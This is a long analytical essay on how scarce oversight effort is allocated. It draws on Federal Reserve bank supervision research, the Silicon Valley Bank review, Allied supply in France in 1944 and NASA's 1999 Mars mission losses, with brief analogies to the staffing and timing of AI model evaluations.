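Twelve regional Reserve Banks do the daily supervision, each with its own staff and district. They can't hire people as quickly as banks get into trouble. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimate that an extra hour of supervision was worth over 50% more in 2009 than in 2006. Many banks' ratings had worsened during the financial crisis, and new companies, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had come under the Fed's supervision. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half, but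 hours stayed scarcer than in 2006 until 2014.

### Hours at small and large banks

The study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, uses the time records of Fed supervisors from 1998 to 2014. It covers 769 companies with at least $1 billion in assets. It excludes smaller companies because staff often record time spent on them against a whole group of banks. The table assumes a full-time supervisor works 1,900 hours a year.

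| | Small banks (under $10 billion) | Large banks ($10 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 81% | 19% |
| Average assets | $3 billion | $163 billion |
| Average hours a year | 314 | 6,868 |
| Equivalent in full-time supervisors | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The large banks received more than four-fifths of the recorded hours. A few giants raise the average size of the large banks, but for most banks hours rise almost in proportion to assets. A bank ten times as large as another with the same rating gets about nine times as many hours. A bank rated 3 gets nearly four times as many hours as one of the same size rated 1.

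It is hard to tell whether supervision works, because supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about. The banks that get the most attention therefore often do worse afterwards. A simple comparison would suggest that attention achieves nothing, just as comparing people who often see doctors with people who rarely do would make medical care look useless.

### Similar banks in different districts

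Hirtle and colleagues got around this problem by using the boundaries of the Fed's districts, which date from 1913. Bank sizes now differ widely between districts. At the end of 2014, the second-largest bank in the St Louis district had $24 billion in assets, while the fifth-largest in the New York district had $516 billion. A $24 billion bank therefore ranks near the top in St Louis but far down the list in New York. Because rank depends on the other banks in the district, a difference in supervisory attention caused by rank shouldn't reflect a problem with the bank itself.

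A bank's size rank within its district affects how much attention supervisors give it. Hirtle and colleagues found that the five largest banks in each district, plus any others close in size to the fifth, received at least twice as many supervisory hours as expected from their size, complexity, recent performance and rating. They then compared the financial results of each of these banks from 1991 to 2014 with those of two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts.

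The top banks' earnings fluctuated about 40% less than those of their matches, and the share of their loans in serious arrears was about a quarter lower. The difference in bad loans was greatest when the whole industry was doing badly. Yet the two groups were about equally profitable, and their growth rates did not clearly differ. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more hours of supervision would reduce the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9% to 10%. To become equally safe without the extra supervision, a bank would need additional capital worth about 1.5% to 2% of its assets.

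The evidence on volatility is stronger than the evidence on bad loans. When the researchers allowed for conditions in each district, the difference in the average level of bad loans could have been due to chance. A top local bank may also have advantages that the matching missed, such as more loyal customers. But the researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits, and they got similar results in a smaller sample when they also matched on recent profits, growth and market value.

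It is unclear how supervisors used the extra hours. Top banks did not receive significantly more formal instructions than the others, so the benefit may have come from routine conversations with managers. The largest banks could not be compared because there were no similar banks elsewhere without top status. The results therefore apply to banks with less than about $100 billion in assets and don't show whether more hours make a trillion-dollar bank safer.

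### How much risk an extra hour removes

Eisenbach and colleagues wanted to know what the other banks lose when one bank gets more attention, so they built a model of a whole district. Its supervisors have a fixed number of hours. They divide them so as to make the banks' chances of getting into trouble as small as possible in total, after giving more weight to the banks they care about most. The chance that a bank will be in trouble the following year is

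Φ(*r* − γ ln *H* + αγ ln *A*)

Here *r* is the risk reflected in the bank's rating, *H* is the hours of supervision it gets and *A* is its assets. The number γ measures how strongly supervision reduces risk, and α measures how quickly the hours needed rise with size. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

The main measure of trouble is *severe stress*, which means the bank fails or has a rating of 4 or 5 at some point in the year. For this measure, γ is about 0.25. Doubling a bank's hours would then reduce a 10% chance of severe stress to 7.3%, and a 1% chance to 0.6%, so it removes much more risk at the weaker bank. Supervisors in the model therefore move hours between banks until one more hour would reduce weighted risk (a bank's risk multiplied by its weight) by the same amount at every bank.

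To estimate γ, the researchers needed differences in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. They used district rank, as Hirtle and colleagues had done. They also used the workload at other banks, since a bank gets fewer hours when its neighbours are large or in poor condition relative to the staff available. Finally, they used the examination timetable. Small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every two years, so they get about half as many hours in the year after one.

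All of these methods gave results in the same direction, whereas a simple comparison found no effect. The researchers report that doubling hours lowers the chance of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points on average, from a typical level of 5.3%, but their formula uses natural logarithms, so it implies a drop of about 1.6 points. Their equivalent figure for failure, about one point, is twice the average failure rate of 0.5%. A probability can't fall below zero, so this estimate is useful only for small changes in hours.

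Supervision seems to work mainly by preventing very bad years. For example, it made unusually large provisions for bad loans less likely but had little effect on average results. An evaluator who judged supervisors by the typical bank might therefore conclude that they accomplish little.

### Larger banks need fewer hours for their size

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate α at about 0.6, so a bank that is 10% larger needs only 6% more hours for the same protection. If a $10 billion bank needs 1,000 hours, a $100 billion bank with the same rating needs about 4,000, and ten separate $10 billion banks need 10,000. The saving may arise because supervisors can use what they learn about one part of a bank in the others. It may also arise because larger banks spread their lending more widely, which makes them safer. The study can't separate these explanations. The estimate of α varies from 0.52 to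 0.76, depending on the measure of trouble.

In practice, the $100 billion bank gets about nine times as many hours as the $10 billion one, more than double what it would need for equal protection. The researchers infer that supervisors care much more about trouble at large banks, presumably because it can spread to other banks.

They also infer that supervisors give too few hours to banks in poor condition, if the aim is to minimise distress. Banks rated 4 or 5 already get more than three times the hours of banks rated 1, but in the model they should get even more. This may be because supervisors exaggerate small risks at healthy banks or are too hopeful about weak ones. A more favourable explanation is that supervisors have to spend some time at healthy banks to learn whether they are still healthy, and the model doesn't distinguish an hour spent finding a problem from an hour spent fixing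 one.

### What small banks lost after 2008

After the financial crisis, the Fed deliberately paid more attention to large banks. For a given size and rating, supervisory hours fell by more than 20% at small banks and rose by almost half at large ones. Small banks lost hours even though the total was growing.

Eisenbach and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened without this shift. The table shows the change in risk they attribute to the shift, in percentage points a year.

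| Change in the chance of | Small banks | Large banks | All banks, counted equally | All banks, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | +1.10 | −0.12 | +0.88 | +0.02 |
| Failure | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Very low profit | +0.91 | −0.16 | +0.72 | −0.01 |

The shift put about one more of every 100 small banks into severe stress each year, while it kept one of every 100 large banks out of severe stress about every eight years. The gain at large banks was small partly because they were already getting a lot of attention and were less likely to reach severe stress.

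Whether the shift was worthwhile depends on how much more harm a large bank's troubles do than a small bank's. If harm is proportional to assets, the extra severe stress at small banks slightly outweighs the reduction at large ones. The shift breaks even if each dollar of assets in a troubled large bank does about 1.6 times as much harm as a dollar in a small one. That is plausible when one bank's failure can bring down others, but the study doesn't measure how failures spread. Small banks can also get into trouble together, for instance when they have made similar loans, and may then do more harm than if they had failed separately.

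These figures are model estimates, not a count of banks that failed because they lost supervision hours. The researchers did not use the shift itself to estimate the effect of supervision because large banks also faced many other new rules after 2008. But the direction of the result should hold if extra hours reduce risk and each additional hour at the same bank reduces it by less.

When trouble at some banks requires more attention, supervisors take the time from small banks rather than large ones, according to Eisenbach (2016), which describes an earlier version of the study. The extra attention to each district's top banks also leaves less time for smaller banks. In the model, removing that extra attention would cut the average chance of severe stress by 0.57 points with banks counted equally, but make almost no difference with banks weighted by size.

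An AI model that thousands of products depend on should likewise get more attention than its market share alone would justify, because a fault in it can affect all of them. But an evaluator that moves testers to it from smaller systems should estimate which faults it will miss in those systems, especially if several other teams already test the large model at length.

### Hiring early and sharing staff

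Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower through the crisis and its aftermath if the Fed had started 2007 with its 2014 staffing level. Most of the benefit would have come in 2007 and 2008, before new recruits arrived. Sharing staff hours across districts would have helped less. With banks weighted by size, it would have cut severe stress by about 0.24 points, because districts with large banks tended to be short of staff, but it would have made no clear difference to the average bank.

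Keeping extra staff costs money in quiet years. The researchers calculate that a 1% larger Fed supervision budget would have cost $16 million in 2017 and prevented about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. If other agencies' budgets had to grow as well, the cost would have been $47 million.

The $270 million estimate is probably too high, because it applies the average reduction in failures to all the assets the Fed supervises, and most of those assets belong to large banks, which rarely fail. The average bank's chance of failure is 0.53% a year, compared with 0.08% when banks are weighted by size. If the benefit shrinks in the same proportion, it falls to about $40 million, a little less than the full cost. Hiring would then be worthwhile mainly because it prevents some of the damage that failures do to other banks and the economy, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

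### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in what was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history. The next month, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. One of the review's four main findings was that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks.

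Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was as it grew larger and more complex, and when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough about them. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* summarises these findings as misjudging the problems and then acting too slowly.

The remaining finding is that a change in supervisory policy had, in Barr's view, "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards" (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). According to KQED, the Fed blamed 2019 rule changes that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, along with a culture of less assertive supervision. The rule changes adjusted a bank's requirements to its size. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review as saying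 that Silicon Valley Bank consequently faced lower capital and liquidity requirements (liquidity is the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps to meet withdrawals). The Fed thought higher requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

The four main findings do not include a shortage of staff. Overworked supervisors may be more likely to misjudge a bank, but extra hours would not have been enough if supervisors were reluctant to act on what they already knew. OpenAI had the same problem in June 2026, when staff traced an alert to a cyber evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

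Critics dispute the finding on policy. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more blame on inflation and the Fed's tightening of financial conditions than on the 2018 reform of rules for midsize banks. The Fed was also reviewing itself, so it had an interest in the outcome. Barr had taken over only in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, so the finding on policy was largely a criticism of his predecessor.

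### When a bank or an AI system outgrows its tier

A bank's size is a reasonable guide to how much harm its failure could do, but a poor one to how likely it is to fail. Size also goes out of date as soon as a bank starts growing quickly. Barr had asked for particular attention to the rules for fast-growing firms, according to the preface published with the review (Federal Reserve, 2023).

Suppose supervisors move a bank into a stricter tier when its average assets over the past year reach $10 billion. A bank growing by 5% a year will enter the tier about six months after its actual assets pass $10 billion, when it has about $10.2 billion. A bank that doubles every year will enter after nearly the same delay, but it will already have almost $14 billion. If supervisors then need a year to assemble a larger team, the slower-growing bank will have $10.8 billion when the team is ready and the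 faster-growing one about $28 billion.

To have the team ready when each bank reaches $10 billion, supervisors would have to start preparing when the slow bank has $9.5 billion and the fast one only $5 billion. They could do this by assigning banks to tiers based on the size they are likely to reach within a year. But many fast-growing banks slow down, and supervisors would waste hours preparing for them. Briefly checking every few months whether the growth is continuing would avoid some of that waste. Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that even a bank in the right tier needs supervisors who recognise its problems and are willing to act.

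AI systems can outgrow a tier much faster. The computing power used to train a model, one of the British institute's criteria, changes little after release, but the number of users can multiply within months. Suppose an evaluator fully tests any model that reaches a million users, and needs three months to find testers and finish the work. If the number of users doubles every month, the model will have eight million by the time the results arrive. To finish by the time the model reaches a million users, the evaluator would have to start at 125,000. Developers' capability triggers would not catch this growth, because the model may not have changed.

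## The Allied armies in France, 1944

A bank that doubles in size every year can outgrow its supervisors' preparations. The Allied armies in France similarly outran their supply system in August 1944, and their commanders had to choose which armies to keep moving. Historians still disagree about whether they chose well.

The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June under their supreme commander, General Dwight Eisenhower. By September, the British and Canadian armies of Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's 21 Army Group were in the north. To their south was General Omar Bradley's 12th Army Group, which included the American First Army and General George Patton's Third Army. A smaller group of armies was advancing from southern France with its own supply line through Marseille.

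### Ahead of schedule and short of trucks

Allied planners expected the Germans to defend each major river in turn. They thought the Allied armies would reach the Seine about 90 days after the landings and wait there for at least a month while supplies caught up. Instead, the Germans held the Allies near the coast for seven weeks and then retreated in disorder. The Allies reached the Seine 11 days early and kept going. The US Army historian Roland Ruppenthal, in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*, calculates that between 25 August and 12 September they covered ground that the plan had allowed 260 days for.

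Engineers could not extend railways and pipelines at that speed. The plan called for supplying 12 American divisions at the Seine on the 90th day. By then the Communications Zone, which supplied the American armies, was supporting 16 divisions 150 miles beyond the river, according to *The Tyranny of Logistics* (1959), a chapter of Ruppenthal's official history. Most of the supplies on the Continent were still in Normandy, and by mid-September the supply lines were 450 miles long. The table shows how far deliveries fell short.

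| American needs and deliveries, 1944 | Tons a day |
|---|---|
| Needed by one division and its supporting troops | 650 |
| Needed by 22 divisions, their air force and forward bases in early October | 18,800 |
| Average deliveries to the forward areas in September | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| Deliveries to First Army around 12 September | 3,300 |
| Deliveries to Third Army around 12 September | 2,500 |

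The two armies were getting about half of what they required, partly because American ports and beaches landed less than 35,000 tons a day while more than 100 cargo ships waited offshore. But there were too few trucks to clear even the cargo that had landed, so any additional cargo would mostly have piled up on the coast.

This weakens a common criticism of the campaign, that the Allies failed to seize key ports in Brittany. The plan had relied on those ports to land nearly 14,000 tons a day, but in early August commanders sent most of Third Army east instead. Williams's *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During Operation OVERLORD* attributes the halt at the German border to this failure, along with unclear command and poor supply planning. The ports would have provided some insurance against bad weather on the beaches. However, the Germans wrecked the port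 of Brest before the Americans captured it on 20 September, and by then the front was 400 to 500 miles away. Cargo landed in Brittany would have needed the same scarce trucks.

### The Red Ball Express

The main emergency measure was the Red Ball Express, a truck route that ran from 25 August to 16 November. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Black WWII Soldiers Who Spirited Supplies to the Allied Front Line* reports that 23,000 American drivers and loaders worked on it, 70% of them Black. On its busiest day, 29 August, nearly 6,000 vehicles carried 12,342 tons, according to HistoryNet.

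The route could not keep up that pace. Over its 81 days it carried 412,193 tons, or 5,088 a day, according to *Transportation Developments*, another chapter of the official history. In the last week of September, 1,542 trucks set out each day, carrying an average of 5.3 tons. The round trip averaged 714 miles and took about three days, so roughly 4,600 of the 5,400 trucks assigned to the route were on it at any time.

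At that rate each truck delivered about 1.8 tons a day, and one division needed about 360 trucks driving continuously. Eisenhower later pointed out that each mile the front advanced added two miles to a truck's journey. If the front had advanced another 100 miles and the trucks had kept the same average speed, the division would have needed about 465 trucks.

The trucks also wore out. Drivers overloaded them, drove too fast and skipped maintenance. The sharp lids of discarded ration cans cut the tyres. By the end of September, trucks needed 1,500 repairs a day, and about a third of replacement vehicles were for those lost in accidents, which often involved tired or reckless drivers. Supply officers had expected to replace 2% of their standard trucks in each period. By the end of the year, they wanted to plan for 8%. The truck shortage was therefore partly self-reinforcing, as overload can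 be in product development.

The Communications Zone found more trucks by taking them from other work. By early September, it had immobilised three newly arrived divisions and used their vehicles to form truck companies. It also took trucks from the ports and postponed deliveries of spare parts and replacement equipment. These measures helped keep the leading divisions moving for a few weeks, but the armies still needed the postponed supplies in October, along with winter clothing.

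### What Montgomery and Eisenhower disagreed about

On 23 August, Montgomery asked Eisenhower to put his main effort into a single advance in the north. He wanted at least 12 American divisions to join his own armies, and he wanted Patton's Third Army to stop so that its supplies could go to the northern advance. The objective was the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and later Berlin. Eisenhower preferred to bring all his armies up to the Rhine on a broad front, open more ports and then advance into Germany.

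Montgomery assumed that the German army in the west was too weak to stop a strong attack if it came immediately. Eisenhower largely agreed, writing on 5 September that the German armies were completely defeated and that the Allies now needed only speed. But if the Germans were that weak, several smaller attacks might also succeed. Montgomery's case for concentrating forces was strongest if the Germans could stop a weak attack but not a strong one. Similarly, a testing team with a long set-up time finds nothing if it divides its days among too many deployments.

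Montgomery also thought that stopping other armies would free enough transport. Eisenhower replied that no reallocation of existing resources could sustain an advance to Berlin. They also disagreed about whether the advance could begin before ships were using Antwerp, the large Belgian port near the front. Montgomery's chief supply officer, Miles Graham, was confident that smaller ports on the Channel could support the British armies. Graham was probably right about the British, who had fewer troops and a shorter supply line, but Montgomery wanted American divisions too, and their supplies came from Normandy.

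The size of the force was also a problem. Montgomery had first imagined about 40 divisions, which he thought would be strong enough to fear nothing. At the American rate of supply, they would have needed 26,000 tons a day. A smaller force would have been easier to supply but more exposed. Eisenhower thought a long column heading for Berlin would have to leave behind division after division to guard its flanks.

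Finally, the two men expected different results from a successful attack. Montgomery warned that the war would last well into 1945 if the Allies missed this chance. Eisenhower had told reporters in August that Hitler expected to be executed after a defeat and would fight to the end. If Eisenhower was right, Germany might not have surrendered quickly even after losing the Ruhr.

Patton had his own proposal for a concentrated attack, further south. The table compares the main plans.

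| Plan | Who would advance | Who would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patton's drive towards Frankfurt, late August | 10 to 12 divisions under Third Army | The other armies, with the British at the Seine or just beyond |
| Montgomery's northern thrust, August | 21 Army Group and at least 12 American divisions | Third Army |
| A thrust to Berlin, studied in September | Three British and two American corps (a corps is a group of divisions) | 22 American divisions, ten of them stripped of their trucks |
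| Eisenhower's broad front, 13 September | 21 Army Group, then First Army, then Third Army | Armies waiting for their turn, in practice mainly Third Army |

Under the broad front strategy, Eisenhower planned a series of attacks and moved priority from one army to another, because the Allies did not have enough supplies to attack everywhere at once. He also agreed that the main effort belonged in the north. The dispute was therefore largely about how completely and how soon to stop the other armies, and how far to advance before opening the port of Antwerp.

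Politics also limited Eisenhower's choices. D'Este (2009), in *A Lingering Controversy*, argues that it was politically impossible to let the British win the war with a narrow thrust. Most of the Allied troops were American, and the United States was about to hold a presidential election. This would have constrained Eisenhower even if he had had enough trucks.

### Whether trucks could have supplied the thrust

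According to *The Tyranny of Logistics*, Eisenhower's headquarters calculated that a thrust to Berlin would need 489 truck companies, and the Allies had 347. Aircraft might carry 2,000 tons a day, equal to 60 more companies, and taking vehicles from British and American units could provide another 181. The total of 588 would have been about a fifth more than the plan needed.

That margin could easily have disappeared. Air supply had repeatedly fallen short of predictions. On a truck route that opened in October, companies typically had only 32 working vehicles instead of 40. If the 528 truck companies in the Berlin plan had been short by the same proportion, they would have carried only as much as 422 or so full-strength companies. Even with the whole airlift, the plan would then have been slightly short of transport.

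The study also assumed that the main Allied forces would reach the Rhine by 15 September, and that ships would already be unloading 1,500 tons a day at Antwerp. Trains would carry supplies to railheads at Brussels, Châlons-sur-Marne and Paris, where trucks would collect them. The Allies met neither deadline. Even if they had, they could have supplied only three American divisions as far forward as Berlin, and those at a reduced rate. Ruppenthal concludes that the operation was "quite infeasible".

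An advance that stopped at the Ruhr would have been much easier to supply. In *Supplying War*, first published in 1977, Martin van Creveld (2004) asked whether the European war could have ended in 1944. He calculated that the Allies could have supplied an advance as far as Dortmund, on the eastern side of the Ruhr, but he doubted whether their supply system was flexible enough to make this a real alternative to the broad front.

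The farther the Allies advanced, the fewer divisions they could supply. A rough calculation from Ruppenthal's figures, separate from van Creveld's own, shows by how much. In mid-September, First and Third Armies together received 5,800 tons a day. If First Army had taken all of it, it could have fully supplied about nine divisions at the German border. If deliveries had fallen in proportion to the longer journey from Normandy, about 4,700 tons a day would have reached Dortmund, roughly 100 miles past the border, enough for seven divisions. About 3,100 tons would have reached Berlin, some 400 miles past the border, enough for fewer than five.

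This calculation leaves out the British divisions, which had their own supply line. It assumes that Antwerp stays closed, the railheads don't move and the trucks don't wear out any further. It also allots nothing to Third Army, whose soldiers would still have had to eat and defend themselves after they stopped advancing. If Third Army had kept 1,000 tons a day, First Army could have supplied six divisions at Dortmund instead of seven. But an airlift of 2,000 tons a day would have supplied three more, and moving the railheads forward would have shortened the trucks' journeys. These figures suggest that a fairly small American force could have advanced to the Ruhr, but not to Berlin.

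Van Creveld's result is compatible with D'Este's main objection on supply, that the Allies may not have been able to sustain a thrust beyond the Ruhr. Ruppenthal raises a problem that would have affected even the shorter advance. By mid-September, the armies' tanks and trucks were badly worn after the race across France, and there were almost no spare parts near the front. A calculation in tons a day can therefore make an army look ready to advance when many of its vehicles need repair.

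The armies also had to survive after reaching their objective. In September, Eisenhower thought a week or ten days of bad weather in the Channel could paralyse Allied operations, because so much cargo came in over open beaches. An advance that delayed the opening of Antwerp might have put a force in the Ruhr just as autumn storms cut off its supplies. This would have mattered little if the Germans had surrendered at once, but the planners who considered Patton's version thought the Allies would be close to disaster if the Germans didn't surrender.

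### Market Garden and the port of Antwerp

Fuel shortages had stopped Third Army at the river Meuse for several days around the start of September, and some First Army units also ran short. But on 12 September, both armies reported that they had enough fuel and ammunition to reach the Rhine. Bradley let both continue, on condition that Patton go on the defensive if he couldn't get most of his army across the Moselle within a few days. German resistance stiffened, and neither army reached the Rhine that month. More fuel in early September might have got them further before the Germans recovered, but fuel alone would not have solved the problem.

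On 17 September, Montgomery launched Operation Market Garden. Airborne troops landed in the Netherlands to seize a series of bridges, the last over the Rhine at Arnhem, while ground forces advanced along a single road to join them. The Germans held up the ground forces, and by 25 September the British had lost the battle at Arnhem.

Some Americans complained that the operation had taken their supplies. About eight American truck companies delivered 650 tons a day to Brussels for it, enough to supply one division. Nearly half of this went to the two American airborne divisions taking part. The trucks would have made little difference to Third Army's prospects, especially since they started running only after the Germans had stopped the pursuit.

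The delay in opening Antwerp did far more harm. British troops captured the port almost undamaged on 4 September, but the Germans still held the banks of the Scheldt, the estuary that ships had to pass through to reach it. In mid-October, Eisenhower ordered Montgomery to put all his resources into clearing the estuary. The fighting there ended on 8 November, and the first large cargo ship entered the port on 28 November, 85 days after its capture.

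Trucks from Antwerp drove an average of 90 miles to the forward depots, carried 8.7 tons and made the round trip in 20 hours. Each could deliver about ten tons a day, nearly six times as much as a truck on the Red Ball route. Part of the gain came from larger vehicles, but even with Red Ball's average load, the Antwerp trucks would have delivered more than three times as much. Opening the port earlier would have taken troops away from the advance for a few weeks, but every truck would then have delivered more for the rest of the campaign.

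By then, unloading was becoming the limit. In November, railways carried about 23,000 tons a day east of the Seine, faster than the forward depots could unload it. The armies also liked to keep their reserves in freight cars, ready to move. By about 10 December, 14,000 loaded cars stood on the tracks east of Paris, more than twice as many as normal operations needed.

The transport staff had learned to prepare for surprises. They had earmarked 80 truck companies to support a breakthrough in November, but the breakthrough didn't happen. When the Germans attacked in December, the staff adapted the plan and quickly moved trucks from the ports to carry troops to the battle.

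These events don't show which strategy was better. Market Garden was a concentrated attack, but it was much smaller than the one Montgomery had proposed in August, and other armies went on fighting elsewhere. Its failure shows the danger of relying on one road, but it doesn't show that a larger force would have failed three weeks earlier. The war's continuation until May 1945 doesn't prove that the broad front was a mistake either, because nobody knows how the Germans would have responded to the alternative. After the war, the German commander in the west, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, agreed that a concentrated attack in the north could have ended it. He knew how weak his front was, but he couldn't be sure that Hitler would have surrendered.

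### Imperial overstretch

The historian Paul Kennedy applied a similar idea to whole states in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that a state's military power depends in the long run on its economic strength relative to its rivals. If its share of the world's wealth shrinks while its commitments remain, it has to spend more of its income on defence, which leaves less to invest in its economy. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" and warned that the United States was at risk of it. The main criticism is that he exaggerated American decline. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, pointed out that the American share of world output was unusually high in 1945 because the war had ruined the country's rivals, so much of the later fall was a return to normal. The American economy then did well in the 1990s even though the country kept most of its commitments. The Soviet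 Union's collapse fits the thesis better, but it is always easier to see that commitments were excessive after a state has declined.

### Enemies and fuel

Patton's drive to Frankfurt would have had an exposed northern flank about 300 miles long, where the Germans could have attacked and cut its supply line. An AI evaluator that concentrates on one model faces a somewhat different danger. Flaws in the neglected models may harm people, but they won't disrupt the evaluator's work on the first model. The comparison is closer for deliberate misuse, because criminals, like an enemy army, can look for weak safeguards and move to the models that testers have ignored.

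Armies also use up their supplies. A gallon of fuel burned by Third Army could not move First Army, but an evaluator can run the same test on many models, as the British institute plans to do with its Zero Energy network. Effort spent building a good test can therefore help evaluators examine systems they had set aside while building it. Testers' time is more like fuel, since an expert who spends a week attacking one model can't spend that week on another.

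## NASA's Mars missions of 1998 and 1999

In the 1990s, NASA decided to run many more missions at once without a matching increase in experienced staff. Between September and December 1999, it lost all four spacecraft it had sent to Mars the previous winter. Investigators examined how staff had divided their time, so these missions show what can happen when a few specialists serve several projects.

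### Many small missions instead of a few large ones

Daniel Goldin became NASA's administrator in 1992. About two months later, he asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's main centre for planetary spacecraft, how they could do everything "better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety". Until then, NASA had concentrated on a few large missions that each took many years and could cost over a billion dollars. Under the policy of "faster, better, cheaper", it would launch smaller spacecraft more often, each with narrower aims.

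The best-known success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997 and released a small rover. The mission cost a fifteenth as much as the Viking missions of the 1970s and took half as long to develop, according to Breaking Defense. Howard McCurdy's 2001 history of the policy counts 16 missions between 1992 and 1999, and nine of the first ten succeeded.

Part of the argument for the policy was that many small missions spread the risk. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), by a panel under the retired aerospace executive Thomas Young, explains that one failure then does less damage to the scientific programme. Suppose NASA can afford either one large mission with a 95% chance of success or 15 small ones with a two in three chance each. The large mission has a 5% chance of leaving NASA with nothing. On average five of the small missions will fail, but the chance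 of losing all 15 is about 1 in 14 million.

That figure assumes the failures are independent. If the same overworked people serve several spacecraft, one weakness can affect them all, as the faulty test environment at Irregular affected four AI developers. NASA also has to learn from its failures, and its funders have to tolerate them.

The policy required more managers as well as more spacecraft. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), JPL went from running one to four flight projects at a time to running 10 to 15 within three years, while some of its most experienced managers retired. Competent but inexperienced managers ran all the missions that failed at Mars in 1999.

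### Pounds and newtons

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from a lander that would follow. Its solar panel stuck out on one side, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn the spacecraft. Flywheels absorbed the turning force, and small thrusters fired from time to time to slow the flywheels down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators had to account for each firing in their calculations.

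Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, gave the navigators a file with the strength of each push from its thrusters. The specification called for metric units (newton-seconds), but the ground software used pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The table shows how their estimate of the spacecraft's lowest altitude on arrival changed, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

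| Date in September 1999 | Lowest altitude on arrival |
|---|---|
| 15 September, target of the last planned course correction | 226 km |
| The following week | 150 to 170 km |
| 23 September, about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The spacecraft could not survive below about 80 km. NASA lost its signal on 23 September and never recovered it.

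The navigators had seen signs of trouble for months. At first, faults in the files prevented them from using the data, so they estimated the effect of each thruster firing from emails giving its timing. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week they saw that the figures were too low. The error was hard to measure because radio tracking measures how fast a spacecraft is moving towards or away from Earth, and these firings pushed it mostly sideways. One way of calculating the path consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did, but nobody resolved the difference.

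The navigators discussed the conflicting data by email instead of filing the formal report that would have required someone to follow up. Some people on the project didn't know what those reports were for. The navigators also didn't learn until long after launch that the spacecraft calculated each push itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The board thought comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have revealed the mistake.

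A final course correction might still have saved the mission. Staff discussed one shortly before arrival, but they had not completed the necessary analysis and tests, and the spacecraft's automatic arrival sequence left no time for the maneuver. They also worried that changing the orbit could make the spacecraft late for its work as the lander's relay. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft's engineers about the discrepancies. The wrong units were discovered two days later.

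### One navigator for the orbiter

The navigators worked for an operations project that was flying Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the older Mars Global Surveyor at the same time. Young's team counted a fourth mission, Stardust, among the project's duties. The navigation team's leader and one navigator handled Mars Climate Orbiter. Watching one spacecraft around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. The board doubted that even three navigators could easily provide that coverage.

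Mars Global Surveyor also needed more attention than planned, because a damaged solar panel had delayed its move into its final orbit. The operations project had no spare staff for the extra work.

The navigators' unfamiliarity with Mars Climate Orbiter probably did as much harm as their workload. Shortly before launch, they took over from the navigation team that had served the project during development. They had missed both main design reviews and all the tests of the ground software. They expected the spacecraft to resemble Mars Global Surveyor, which needed far fewer thruster firings because its solar panels were symmetrical. Engineers had planned to turn Mars Climate Orbiter over every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

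Specialists who are shared between projects can save time by applying what they learn on one to the next. But the navigators relied on their experience of the older spacecraft without learning how the new one differed. They needed set-up time, as an AI tester does with an unfamiliar model, and got very little during the handover.

A second report by the same board (NASA, 2000) found that managers of the Mars programme had given the operations project more work while cutting its staff and budget. Nobody on the project challenged the cuts. The project also had no systems engineer, whose job would have included making sure that the navigators and the spacecraft's engineers understood each other.

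### The test that nobody repeated

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting on schedule as it prepared to enter the atmosphere, and NASA never heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided that the lander would not send data during its descent. The investigators therefore had to work out the probable cause of the loss from tests and analysis, which JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) describes.

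Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the software could shut off the engines. But the sensors could also produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, several kilometres up. The software didn't clear that signal, so when it started checking for touchdown at an altitude of 40 metres, it would have registered a landing and shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

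False signals of this kind were a known problem, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for protection against them, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001). A test of the whole landing system could have revealed the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals didn't appear. Engineers corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test.

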